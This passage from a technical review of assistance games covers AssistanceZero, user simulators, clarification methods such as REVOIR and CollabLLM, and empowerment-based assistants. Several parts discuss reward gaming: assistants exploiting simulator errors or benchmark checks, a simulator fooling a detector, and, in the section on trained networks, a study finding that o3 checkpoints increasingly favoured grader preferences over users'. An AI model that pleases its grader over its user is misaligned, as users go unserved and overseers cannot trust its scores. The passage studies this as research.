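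The imitators predict individual actions best, but their small errors accumulate. One misplaced block can put an imitator in a situation that no recorded player faced, where it has nothing to copy and is more likely to make another mistake. Memory helped the imitators, although in theory an optimal human needs only the current state and $\theta$. Without memory, the best imitator's error rose from 1.89 to 2.13. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a network with memory can use a player's earlier actions to estimate her skill.

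The piKL models predict nearly as well as the imitators and build at close to human speed. The speeds are close partly because Laidlaw and colleagues considered the players' speed when they set the search constant to $c = 30$. At $c = 10$ the combined model built 39% of the house in three minutes, faster than people, and at $c = 50$ it predicted better but built only 65% in ten minutes.

In chess, search improved prediction as well as play. Adding a light search to a network that imitated players rated around 1900 raised the share of their moves it predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Minecraft, search made prediction slightly worse. Prediction error rose from 1.89 to 1.98 when the recorded player was alone, and from 1.99 to 2.20 when she had an assistant. One likely reason is that the Minecraft search plans as if the other player will do nothing. The simulated human therefore never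 plans to teach the assistant, and any teaching in her behaviour comes from the recordings.

### Assistants with unfamiliar partners

Low prediction error doesn't guarantee a useful human model. Milli and Dragan proved that a better predictor of actions can be worse at inferring goals. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with every other model for 100 episodes. Most pairings completed at least as much of the house as the human model did alone, with fewer human actions. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst.

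This is good evidence against assuming that people are rational or Boltzmann-rational builders. It is weaker evidence that piKL assistants work well with people in general, because six of the eight test partners learned from the same five players. A piKL assistant was therefore mostly tested with models similar to the one it had trained with.

### Imitating an assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained with the combined piKL model and compared it with two assistants that learned by imitation. They modelled these two on how developers build language models.

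The pretrained assistant works like an autocomplete tool such as GitHub Copilot. The combined imitator built 10,000 houses, and a network learned to predict its actions without seeing the blueprint. As an assistant, the network acts mostly when it can predict the human's next action with high confidence. The second assistant adds supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of language-model training in which a model learns to copy good examples. Here the examples came from the experienced player who had helped in half of the recordings. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings to find the best version.

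| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and breaks | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human 27% of her actions, while the imitation assistants saved about 2%. But the fine-tuned assistant had only nine episodes of expert help to copy, far less than language model developers have, while AssistanceZero practised for millions of steps with a score for every block. The result shows that a simulator can turn a few recordings into a lot of useful practice, but it isn't evidence that the margin would be similar where good examples are plentiful.

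Laidlaw and colleagues did not include a full RLHF baseline, and they give three reasons. The first is that RLHF normally assumes a single agent. This is a weak reason, because once the human model is fixed, the assistant does face a single-agent problem, the same one they gave to PPO. The second is that raters would have to judge single steps, more than half of which would be mere movement. That is a fair description of common practice, but raters could have compared minute-long clips of play instead. The third is that SFT alone often comes close to RLHF in language models. That doesn't carry over to this game, where SFT built 3% of the house and left much room for improvement. An RLHF assistant might still have failed, as PPO did even with the true reward. The experiment shows that an assistance game can beat imitation, but not whether it can beat RLHF.

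### Sixteen players

Sixteen people then tested the assistants. Each received a different house that the assistants had never seen and built it five times, first alone for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The order varied so that each condition came first, second, third and last equally often, because people get faster as they learn a house. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. After each round they rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5.

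| Assistant | Average helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

People needed significantly fewer placements and breaks to finish the house with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, $p < 0.05$). Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. They described the fine-tuned assistant as no help at all.

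Each participant tried every condition, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out, and 16 participants are enough to detect a large effect. AssistanceZero's advantage over the fine-tuned assistant is clearly large. The study is less informative about how close AssistanceZero came to human help, partly because all of that help came from one expert. A caption in the paper describes AssistanceZero as "nearly as helpful" as the expert, but the main text describes a sizeable gap, which fits the ratings better.

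The task also favoured the method because participants copied a blueprint. They knew exactly what they were supposed to build, and the simulator's reward matched that goal perfectly. Someone designing their own house may change their mind while building it. The study didn't have participants try assistants trained with the other seven human models, so it can't show whether the choice of piKL made any difference to real people.

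### Changing only the simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) have since made that comparison for conversation. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, they trained copies of one small language model against different simulated users, then let real people choose between the trained copies.

The set-up resembles the language-model version of an assistance game that Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed. A simulated user has an intent, such as getting a text rewritten concisely, and exchanges messages with the assistant for up to five turns. The assistant receives only the messages. Two other language models are also given the intent, and they score the conversation. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to raise that score. The intent corresponds to $\theta$, but the reward is the two models' assessment of how well the assistant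 served it.

Only the simulated user changed, and it took four forms. The simplest was a language model prompted to play a user. The second opened with a real person's first message, and the third had a persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth was the same language model fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

Suh and colleagues tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations with a checklist for judging the next reply. They also paired each assistant with simulated users it hadn't trained with, including one fine-tuned on conversations from a later period.

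| Simulated user in training | WildBench checklist items met | Score with simplest prompted user | Score with unfamiliar fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Prompted | 53.6% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Prompted, real first message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Prompted, with persona | 57.7% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

All four trained assistants look equally good with the simplest prompted user, but their scores are almost ten points apart with the unfamiliar fine-tuned user. A developer who tested an assistant only with its training partner would have missed this difference.

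In the test with people, 283 participants each worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least five turns. At every turn they chose between replies from two anonymous assistants, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. The assistant trained with the simplest prompted user won 50.6% of comparisons with the starting model, which is indistinguishable from chance, so its 20-point gain with that user had brought no measurable benefit to people. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting model and 57.3% with the assistant trained with the prompted user, with margins of error of about four points.

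The fine-tuned user's advantage is moderate and depends on the task. On WildBench, it was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and not significant in mathematics or coding, where the answer depends less on how the user talks. The study with people covered only writing. Both assistants also replied within one shared conversation, so the study couldn't fully measure how well each would steer a whole conversation.

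Suh and colleagues also ran something close to the RLHF comparison missing from the Minecraft work. They trained an assistant without a simulated user by giving it the beginnings of real conversations and having the same judges score its next reply. It met 61.0% of the WildBench items, about the same as the best simulator-trained assistant, but trailed that assistant by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 in full simulated conversations. WildBench suits this method because it also tests a single reply. Even so, the assistant scored higher on WildBench than every assistant trained with a prompted user, so training on whole conversations with an unrealistic simulated user can be worse than training only on single replies.

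A larger model helped only when it had learned from real users. Raising the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters lifted the resulting assistant from 61.5% to 64.8% on WildBench. The persona-prompted simulator did not gain significantly from a newer and larger model. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) reported the stronger result that better assistants make worse simulated users, perhaps because their training rewards complete and orderly messages, which real users seldom write.

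Even a fine-tuned simulator may behave unrealistically as the assistant changes during training, because the assistant leads conversations into situations the recorded users never faced. The assistant may then learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns. That would limit the errors, but the assistant would also benefit less from asking questions whose answers matter later.

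### Making simulated users more human

Language models that play users tend to be easier to help than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. The simulated customers also volunteered more details and complained less.

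Asking a model to behave more like a person has had limited success. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated search user wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Changing the prompt altered averages like these, but a program trained to tell real sessions from simulated ones still did so reliably. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona based on their own findings, some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

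They also tested four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation, and these did no better. Agents succeeded less often with them than with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' failure to follow complicated instructions. This is compatible with Suh and colleagues' result, because a τ-bench customer has to keep track of an order, several constraints and a fallback plan, whereas a WildChat user may only want a paragraph rewritten. The simulators had the same problem as the Minecraft imitators, which resembled people action by action but didn't get the house built.

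Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, pointed to piKL as a model for simulated users that pursue goals while staying close to human behaviour. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, pursued both aims with a different method. They started with a fine-tuned user model and used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying everything in its intent, ending the conversation at the right time and fooling a detector trained to recognise simulated users. When the detector stayed fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages over fewer turns, so Gul and colleagues retrained the detector every 25 steps.

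The finished simulator produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier one. A valid conversation had to cover at least 80% of the intent, end properly and be classified as human by at least one of three detectors. Even with that lenient last condition, more than half of the conversations failed.

Another approach is to model what users leave unsaid. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a user simulator on conversations in which people also reported why they wrote each message and how they felt about the reply. It then rewarded the simulator for showing 13 difficult habits found in those reports, such as gradually changing the requirements or refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with all nine simulated users that were new to both. *Training User Simulators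 with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) likewise gave simulated users a hidden level of satisfaction, and assistants trained with them did better than assistants trained with prompted simulators.

Phan and colleagues report a larger gap between real and simulated customers than Zhou and colleagues do. Their GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with leading language models playing the customers. But Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If both papers rely on the same human data, part of the larger gap comes from the newer agent.

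A simulator can also be realistic for some people and not for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. An assistant trained on them could be much less prepared for some groups of users than for others, and an average score would hide the difference.

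Even with a perfectly realistic user, a simulator still needs an accurate reward. In τ-bench, a program decides whether a conversation succeeded by checking the final state of a database. Zhou and colleagues found that, of the conversations that failed this check, people judged 70.6% successful. Of those that passed, people judged a third to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement comes from known faults in the benchmark, and people can be wrong about whether a booking went through. But an assistant trained on this check would learn to pass it, whether or not the customer got what she wanted.

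## Assistants that converse: asking, acting and being corrected

A conversation with a chatbot can be an assistance game in which most of the actions are messages. The user's request, answers and complaints are all evidence about $\theta$. The assistant can act on its best interpretation or ask a question first. Bayes' rule and the value of information still apply, but $\theta$ is now something like "a vanilla cake for twelve, with no dairy". AssistanceZero could handle more than $10^{400}$ possible houses because it predicted each cell of a fixed grid separately. Sentences have no such grid, and nobody can write a prior that covers everything a person might ask for.

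### Goals that nobody can list

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, defined open-universe assistance games for this setting. These games change one part of CIRL by replacing the single fixed $\theta$ with a set of goals $\{\theta_t^i\}$, each a sentence. Both the number of goals and their content can change at every step $t$. In the paper's example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12, and adds "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. The reward is the number of current goals that the state of the world satisfies.

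Exact inference in such a game is intractable. Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue"), uses language models to approximate it, and they don't claim that it is optimal. After each exchange with the user, GOOD does the following:

1. A language model proposes new sets of goals, based on the latest messages and the sets it already has. It can include goals that the user has implied but not stated.
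2. A language model judges how likely each set is, given the conversation.
3. GOOD drops the sets that look unlikely or no longer relevant.
4. Another prompt gives the likely sets to a model that chooses the next action or the next topic of conversation.

The simple version of the ranking step prompts the model to pick the most likely set. The more elaborate version runs a tournament in which the model compares two sets at a time. After each comparison, the winner gets two win points and the loser gets two loss points. A set with $\alpha$ win points and $\beta$ loss points scores $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a Beta distribution (a standard model of an unknown success rate) measures the score's uncertainty. A set with 4 win points and 2 loss points scores 0.67 with a variance of 0.032. With 8 and 4 points, the score is the same but the variance falls to 0.017. GOOD treats a set as likely only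 if its score is high enough and its variance low enough.

This score ranks the sets but doesn't measure their probability. Suppose three sets have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. A perfect judge would prefer the first set in every comparison, so that set would score 1, although it is more likely to be wrong than right. An assistant that treated the score as a probability would see no reason to ask a question.

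Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included four rewordings of the right answer, the tournament picked one of them every time, while simply asking a model succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, the tournament was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the simple methods, so the difficult part was evidently coming up with the right goal.

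They also tested the whole system in simulated grocery shopping, household robotics and programming, using language models to simulate the users and score the results. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat assistants that relied on the full conversation or a summary of it, though it needed more computation per round. This is modest evidence, because the best of several configurations will often look good by chance. GOOD's large lead on interpretability is even weaker evidence, because the scoring penalised systems that don't display their goals. The display may still be useful, because a user who sees "no nuts" in a list of inferred goals can correct it if it is wrong.

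### When a question is worth asking

GOOD leaves the choice between asking and acting to a language model's judgement. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, calculate it. In their conversational assistance game, the state consists of the outside world and the conversation so far. The players take turns, and the user goes first with a request. The shared reward is

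$$R = G(s, \theta) - C(a^{H}, a^{R}).$$

$G$ measures how well the final result serves the user's fixed intent $\theta$. $C$ covers the user's trouble in reading and answering questions and in receiving the wrong kind of help. A game can end when the assistant gives its answer, or the user can then accept or correct the answer.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, represents the assistant's belief as a short list of possible intents with weights. In their question-answering experiments, a language model proposes five intents and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. Each intent's weight is its rating divided by the total of the ratings. The researchers avoided the probabilities that language models assign to text because typing errors and sentence length can distort them.

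REVOIR then simulates the user's replies. For each intent on the list, a model writes what a user with that intent would answer to a question, or how she would correct a wrong result. REVOIR updates its weights after each imagined reply and works out how good its next action would be. Write $R^{\text{act}}(b)$ for the expected reward of acting under belief $b$, and $b'$ for the belief after a reply. The values of acting and asking are

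$$V^{\text{act}}(b) = R^{\text{act}}(b) + \mathbb{E}\big[R^{\text{act}}(b') - C(\text{correction})\big],$$

$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b')\big] - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{answer}).$$

The second term of $V^{\text{act}}$ is zero whenever the user accepts the result or can't correct it. REVOIR asks only if $V^{\text{ask}}$ is higher.

One of the questions in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' paper is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film, Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake and Sebastian Cabot in a 1973 television film. Suppose the assistant gives these versions weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. A clarifying question and its answer together take 0.2 points off the score, and so does a correction.

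| | The answer ends the conversation | Alice can correct the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Say "Edmund Gwenn" | 0.6 | $0.6 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.92$ |
| Ask which version she means | $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ | 0.8 |

The assistant should ask first if it gets only one attempt, and answer first if Alice can correct it. A question always loses 0.2 points, while a correction is needed only 40% of the time. Asking first would be better only if each correction lost more than 0.5 points. The result also assumes that a wrong answer does no harm before Alice corrects it. If a wrong answer did more than 0.3 points of damage, as sending an email to the wrong person might, the assistant should ask first.

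REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can act too soon. Suppose an assistant is booking a restaurant table for Alice and is unsure of the day and the time, with two equally likely options for each. The booking can't be changed. A correct booking earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and each question loses 0.3. Booking now is worth 0.25, while asking one question and then guessing the rest is worth $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. REVOIR therefore books at once, even though asking both questions is worth $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$.

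### What REVOIR gained

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions with a simulated user who knew the intended meaning. A language model scored each final answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. It shows REVOIR and the information-gain method at the settings that penalised long messages least. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to alternate written reasoning with actions.

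| Method | One attempt: questions | Score | With corrections: questions | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Maximise information gain | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |

Allowing corrections more than halved the number of questions REVOIR asked. The total number of questions and corrections fell from 5.6 to 3.9, though it rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, at the setting with the heaviest penalties. The information-gain method kept asking because it counted greater certainty as a gain even when it wouldn't improve the answer. Accuracy differed little, and plain ReAct scored slightly higher than REVOIR once users could make corrections. With this model, REVOIR's main advantage was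 that it required less input from the user. With two stronger models, REVOIR also gave better answers than ReAct when it had only one attempt.

The second test, ADAPT, is a text simulation of a home where an assistant cooks for a user with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk". REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of users whose profiles were among the examples in its prompt, and 56.0% for new users. A policy that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR. Without any example profiles, REVOIR still satisfied about 50%.

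REVOIR achieved this with a two-phase plan of the kind Shah criticised. It can't yet mix questions with physical actions, so it asked all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way. Most of the benefit here therefore came from choosing good questions and interpreting the answers well.

More reasoning alone didn't produce the same behaviour. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only a little and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of checking whether they need more information.

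Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, had found a similar gap in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer those questions, the models sought clarification at most about 5% of the time. Giving them relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards confident answers, which gives the models little incentive to express uncertainty.

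Both of REVOIR's tests relied on simulated users. In a small check, nine people read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. The simulated user was stricter than these readers, so the experiment probably overstated how many corrections real users would make.

### Training an assistant to ask

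REVOIR needs no training, but each conversation takes a lot of computation. With Llama-3.1-8B, it processed 11,000 to 22,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, compared with 2,600 for ReAct. Training can move that computation to before deployment.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on conversations with a simulated user who has a hidden goal, such as an article to write or a program that must pass certain tests. They score a whole conversation $t$ with goal $g$ by

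$$R^*(t \mid g) = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{length},\, 1) + \text{interactivity}.$$

The task score compares the result with the hidden article, tests or solution. A language model judges interactivity, or how engaging the assistant is. To score a reply, training simulates several ways the conversation could continue and averages their results. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and computing time.

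In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also deletes common words, which she didn't request. Another asks about her preferences first. A judge rating immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but simulating the next turns gave the reply that asked a much higher score.

| Assistant | Similarity to article | Programs passing tests | Maths solved | Interactivity (writing, programming, maths) |
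|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46, 22, 44 |
| Starting model, prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62, 34, 46 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92, 52, 60 |

Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% over the prompted model. In absolute terms, the gains were only 1.8, 2 and 4 points. Interactivity rose much more, but the training rewarded it directly.

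The assistant also learned to ask for clarification in conversations unlike those in its training. On questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the starting model. But it also became more likely to ask when it didn't need to, answering only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, 56.9% of CollabLLM's users rated their document's quality 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the starting model. They also finished 10.4% faster. People using a version that was only prompted to ask questions took longer than either group, and one complained that it asked the same questions repeatedly.

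CollabLLM's training fixes in advance how much a long conversation matters. In Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, the assistant instead receives the penalties as part of its instructions. It can answer directly, answer several interpretations at once, or ask. The reward is

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \cdot (\text{number of questions}) - \beta \cdot (\text{words in the answer}),$$

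where accuracy, from 0 to 100, measures the match with the right answer to the user's hidden interpretation. Listing several interpretations suits a large screen better than a voice assistant in a car, and $\beta$ captures that difference.

The assistant learns by copying its own best conversations, which can reinforce lucky guesses. Suppose two interpretations are equally likely and asking a question loses 20 points. A guess scores 100 if right and 0 if wrong, while asking always scores 80. Copying the single best conversation would therefore teach the assistant to guess. To avoid this, Berant and colleagues first average the scores over all the interpretations. Asking then averages 80 and guessing 50, so they train only on the best conversations in which the assistant asked.

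On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, the trained 9-billion-parameter model earned an average reward of 6.6. Always answering directly earned 1.3, and prompting the same model with the penalties earned −34.5, because it asked and listed far too much. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, training raised the reward from 11.5 to 54.3. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the general-knowledge questions more accurately but earned −15.4. As the penalty for a question rose from 0 to 20, the share of conversations in which it asked one rose from 24% to 50%.

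### Hidden goals and substitutes for them

Berant and colleagues train their assistant on how well it serves a goal it can't see, as an assistance game requires. Other methods reward something that should help with the goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards each question by how much the user's answer raises the log probability that a model assigns to her true goal. This reward increased the success rate of customer-service agents by 3.7%, averaged over five models. In a comparison using one small model, rewarding questions that a judge considered good lowered success on airline tasks from 14.3% to 8.0%, while the information reward raised it to 17.3%. But information isn't always useful, and a simulated user may reveal it too easily. Deng and colleagues had to train with a simulated user that revealed details only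 in reply to specific questions, because a more generous one let the assistant collect rewards for vague questions.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, add a bonus for learning about the user to the ordinary reward for the conversation. If $\phi(b)$ measures how good the assistant's belief about the user is, the bonus at each step is $\gamma\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$. Over $T$ steps, nearly all the terms cancel:

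$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)\big) = \gamma^T\phi(b_T) - \phi(b_0).$$

The assistant can't change $\phi(b_0)$, and the other term approaches zero as the conversation gets longer. Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, while helping the assistant learn sooner that questions are useful. This answers the worry that rewarding information would make an assistant question people endlessly. In a short conversation, though, the other term still rewards the assistant for being well informed at the end, whether or not the information helped the user.

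| Method | What it tries to increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Berant and colleagues | Accuracy on the hidden interpretation, minus questions and words | Hidden goal |
| Wu and colleagues | Match with the hidden result, minus length, plus judged interactivity | Hidden goal and a proxy |
| Wan and colleagues | Reward for the conversation, plus a bonus for learning about the user | Reward that depends on the user, and a proxy |
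| Deng and colleagues | Probability assigned to the true goal | Proxy |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | A model's score for each guessed intent, weighted by belief | Estimate of the hidden goal |

### An assistance game in place of RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing RLHF with a method that uses a simulated user, a hidden task and a judge. CollabLLM has nearly the same structure. CollabLLM and an experiment by Suh and colleagues show that this kind of training works and that people can notice the benefit.

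These experiments are far smaller in scale than the proposal. CollabLLM's tasks came from 100 articles, 600 programming problems and 200 maths problems, and Berant and colleagues trained on about 5,500 questions. The trained models had at most about 9 billion parameters. No developer seems to have publicly reported using an assistance game in place of RLHF for a leading model. Training a general chatbot this way would require hidden tasks covering most of what people use it for, and a reliable way to score each one. Programs can be checked with tests and maths answers against known solutions, but CollabLLM scored documents by how closely their wording matched an existing article, which is a poor measure for someone who wants to write a new one. Tasks without a reliable check have to be scored by another language model, and the assistant might learn to get undeserved high scores from it.

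### What kind of network training produces

One contributor to *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a LessWrong forum discussion, likes CIRL but calls it only a first step, partly because its inference becomes impractical in large environments. Language models ease that problem because they can propose and score goals that no program could list, though relying on trained networks raises a different objection.

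The theory describes an assistant that keeps a belief about $\theta$ and acts on it. Training selects a network that scores well, and networks that work in different ways can earn the same score. Suppose many users in training forget to mention a date. One network might ask about it because it is uncertain what they want, another because it has learned a habit of asking about dates, and a third because it predicts that the judge will approve. The second would fail to ask when a user forgot to name a recipient. The third would stop asking if it came to expect a judge who preferred quick answers. The theorems about uncertain assistants apply only to a network that behaves like the first.

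The trained assistants provide mixed evidence about this. Berant and colleagues' model asked less often as the penalty for questions rose, even at penalties it had never seen in training, so it had learned more than a fixed habit. But it often failed to adjust individual decisions. In cases where raising the penalty from 0 to 20 should have changed whether the model asked, it made the right change 62% of the time on the financial documents and only 45% of the time on general-knowledge questions. CollabLLM's unnecessary questions could also come from a general habit of asking.

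Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested directly whether models try to satisfy their grader. They fine-tuned models on invented documents to teach them that the grader favored one thing and the users or developers favored another. The contrast was needed because a model taught only that its grader prefers a certain style of code may use that style on the assumption that the user prefers it too. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and the later versions followed the grader's preferences more.

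This supports the objection, although the result comes from a single run and o3's training wasn't an assistance game. A game with a judge has the same weakness. Training rewards pleasing the judge and helping the user equally when the judge is right about the user's goal, but favours pleasing the judge when the judge is wrong. Scoring with tests or a stored solution reduces such errors, but it can't show which aim the network has learned. Researchers could run the same test on an assistant like CollabLLM, for example by teaching it that its judge prefers short replies while its users prefer thorough ones.

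Designers can also keep the uncertainty outside the network, as REVOIR and GOOD do. Both list possible goals in plain language, and REVOIR decides when to ask using a few lines of arithmetic that people can check. Trained networks still produce the numbers for that arithmetic by proposing the goals, weighting them and simulating the user's replies. If the right goal is not on the list, REVOIR may act confidently on a wrong one, just as the kitchen assistant would if its prior gave tea a probability of zero.

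## Helping without inferring a reward: assistants that increase human empowerment

The main alternative to these designs drops the belief over θ and rewards the assistant for increasing the person's influence over what happens next, whatever she does with it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) believe that *AvE* reports the first successful test of this idea with real people. They illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors. A person is heading for door C, but a robot that infers goals concludes, wrongly, that she wants B and opens only that door. A robot that increases her influence opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

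### Influence measured in bits

Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed the underlying measure, empowerment, in 2005. It is the most information that a person's actions $A$ could carry about a later state $S'$:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s).$$

$H$ is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing her action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the resulting state.

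Suppose Alice is in a room with one open door. She can stay or leave, and she always ends up where she meant to. If she picks each option half the time, learning her choice removes 1 bit of an observer's uncertainty about where she ends up. No other probabilities remove more, so her empowerment is 1 bit. With three open doors to three different rooms, she has four possible outcomes, and her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If there is only one door and it sticks half the time, her empowerment drops to 0.32 bits.

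Du and colleagues first tried this in a grid where a simulated person is surrounded by heavy blocks that an assistant can move. The table gives results with the person trapped in the centre. The average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Assistant | Person reached her goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
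| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The goal-inferring assistants failed when they put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, and the assistant learned nothing more. When every square was a candidate, the real goal was among them, and with a better human model the assistant might have treated her waiting as a clue, as the pragmatic assistant did when the cook wanted soup. The 50% result is therefore evidence against this inference method more than against inference in general.

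Du and colleagues tested their method with people using Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. A copilot adjusted the controls without access to the site's location. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute, so they measured how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random continuations, and added a small bonus for greater variation to the usual reward for landing. Twenty people landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the bonus. The bonus had taught the copilot to steady the craft. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept the player's options open but prevented landing.

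### A reward from learned representations

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version for larger problems. They use effective empowerment, which measures the information in the person's actual behaviour instead of the most that any behaviour could carry:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big].$$

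Here $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later, and that number tends to be larger when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The sum gives the assistant a reason to clear a path that the person will need only later. An assistant that considered only the current step did far worse.

Three neural networks estimate the information. Each turns its input into a representation, which is a list of numbers:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ represents the current state and both players' actions.
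- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ leaves out the human's action.
- $\psi(s^+)$ represents a later state.

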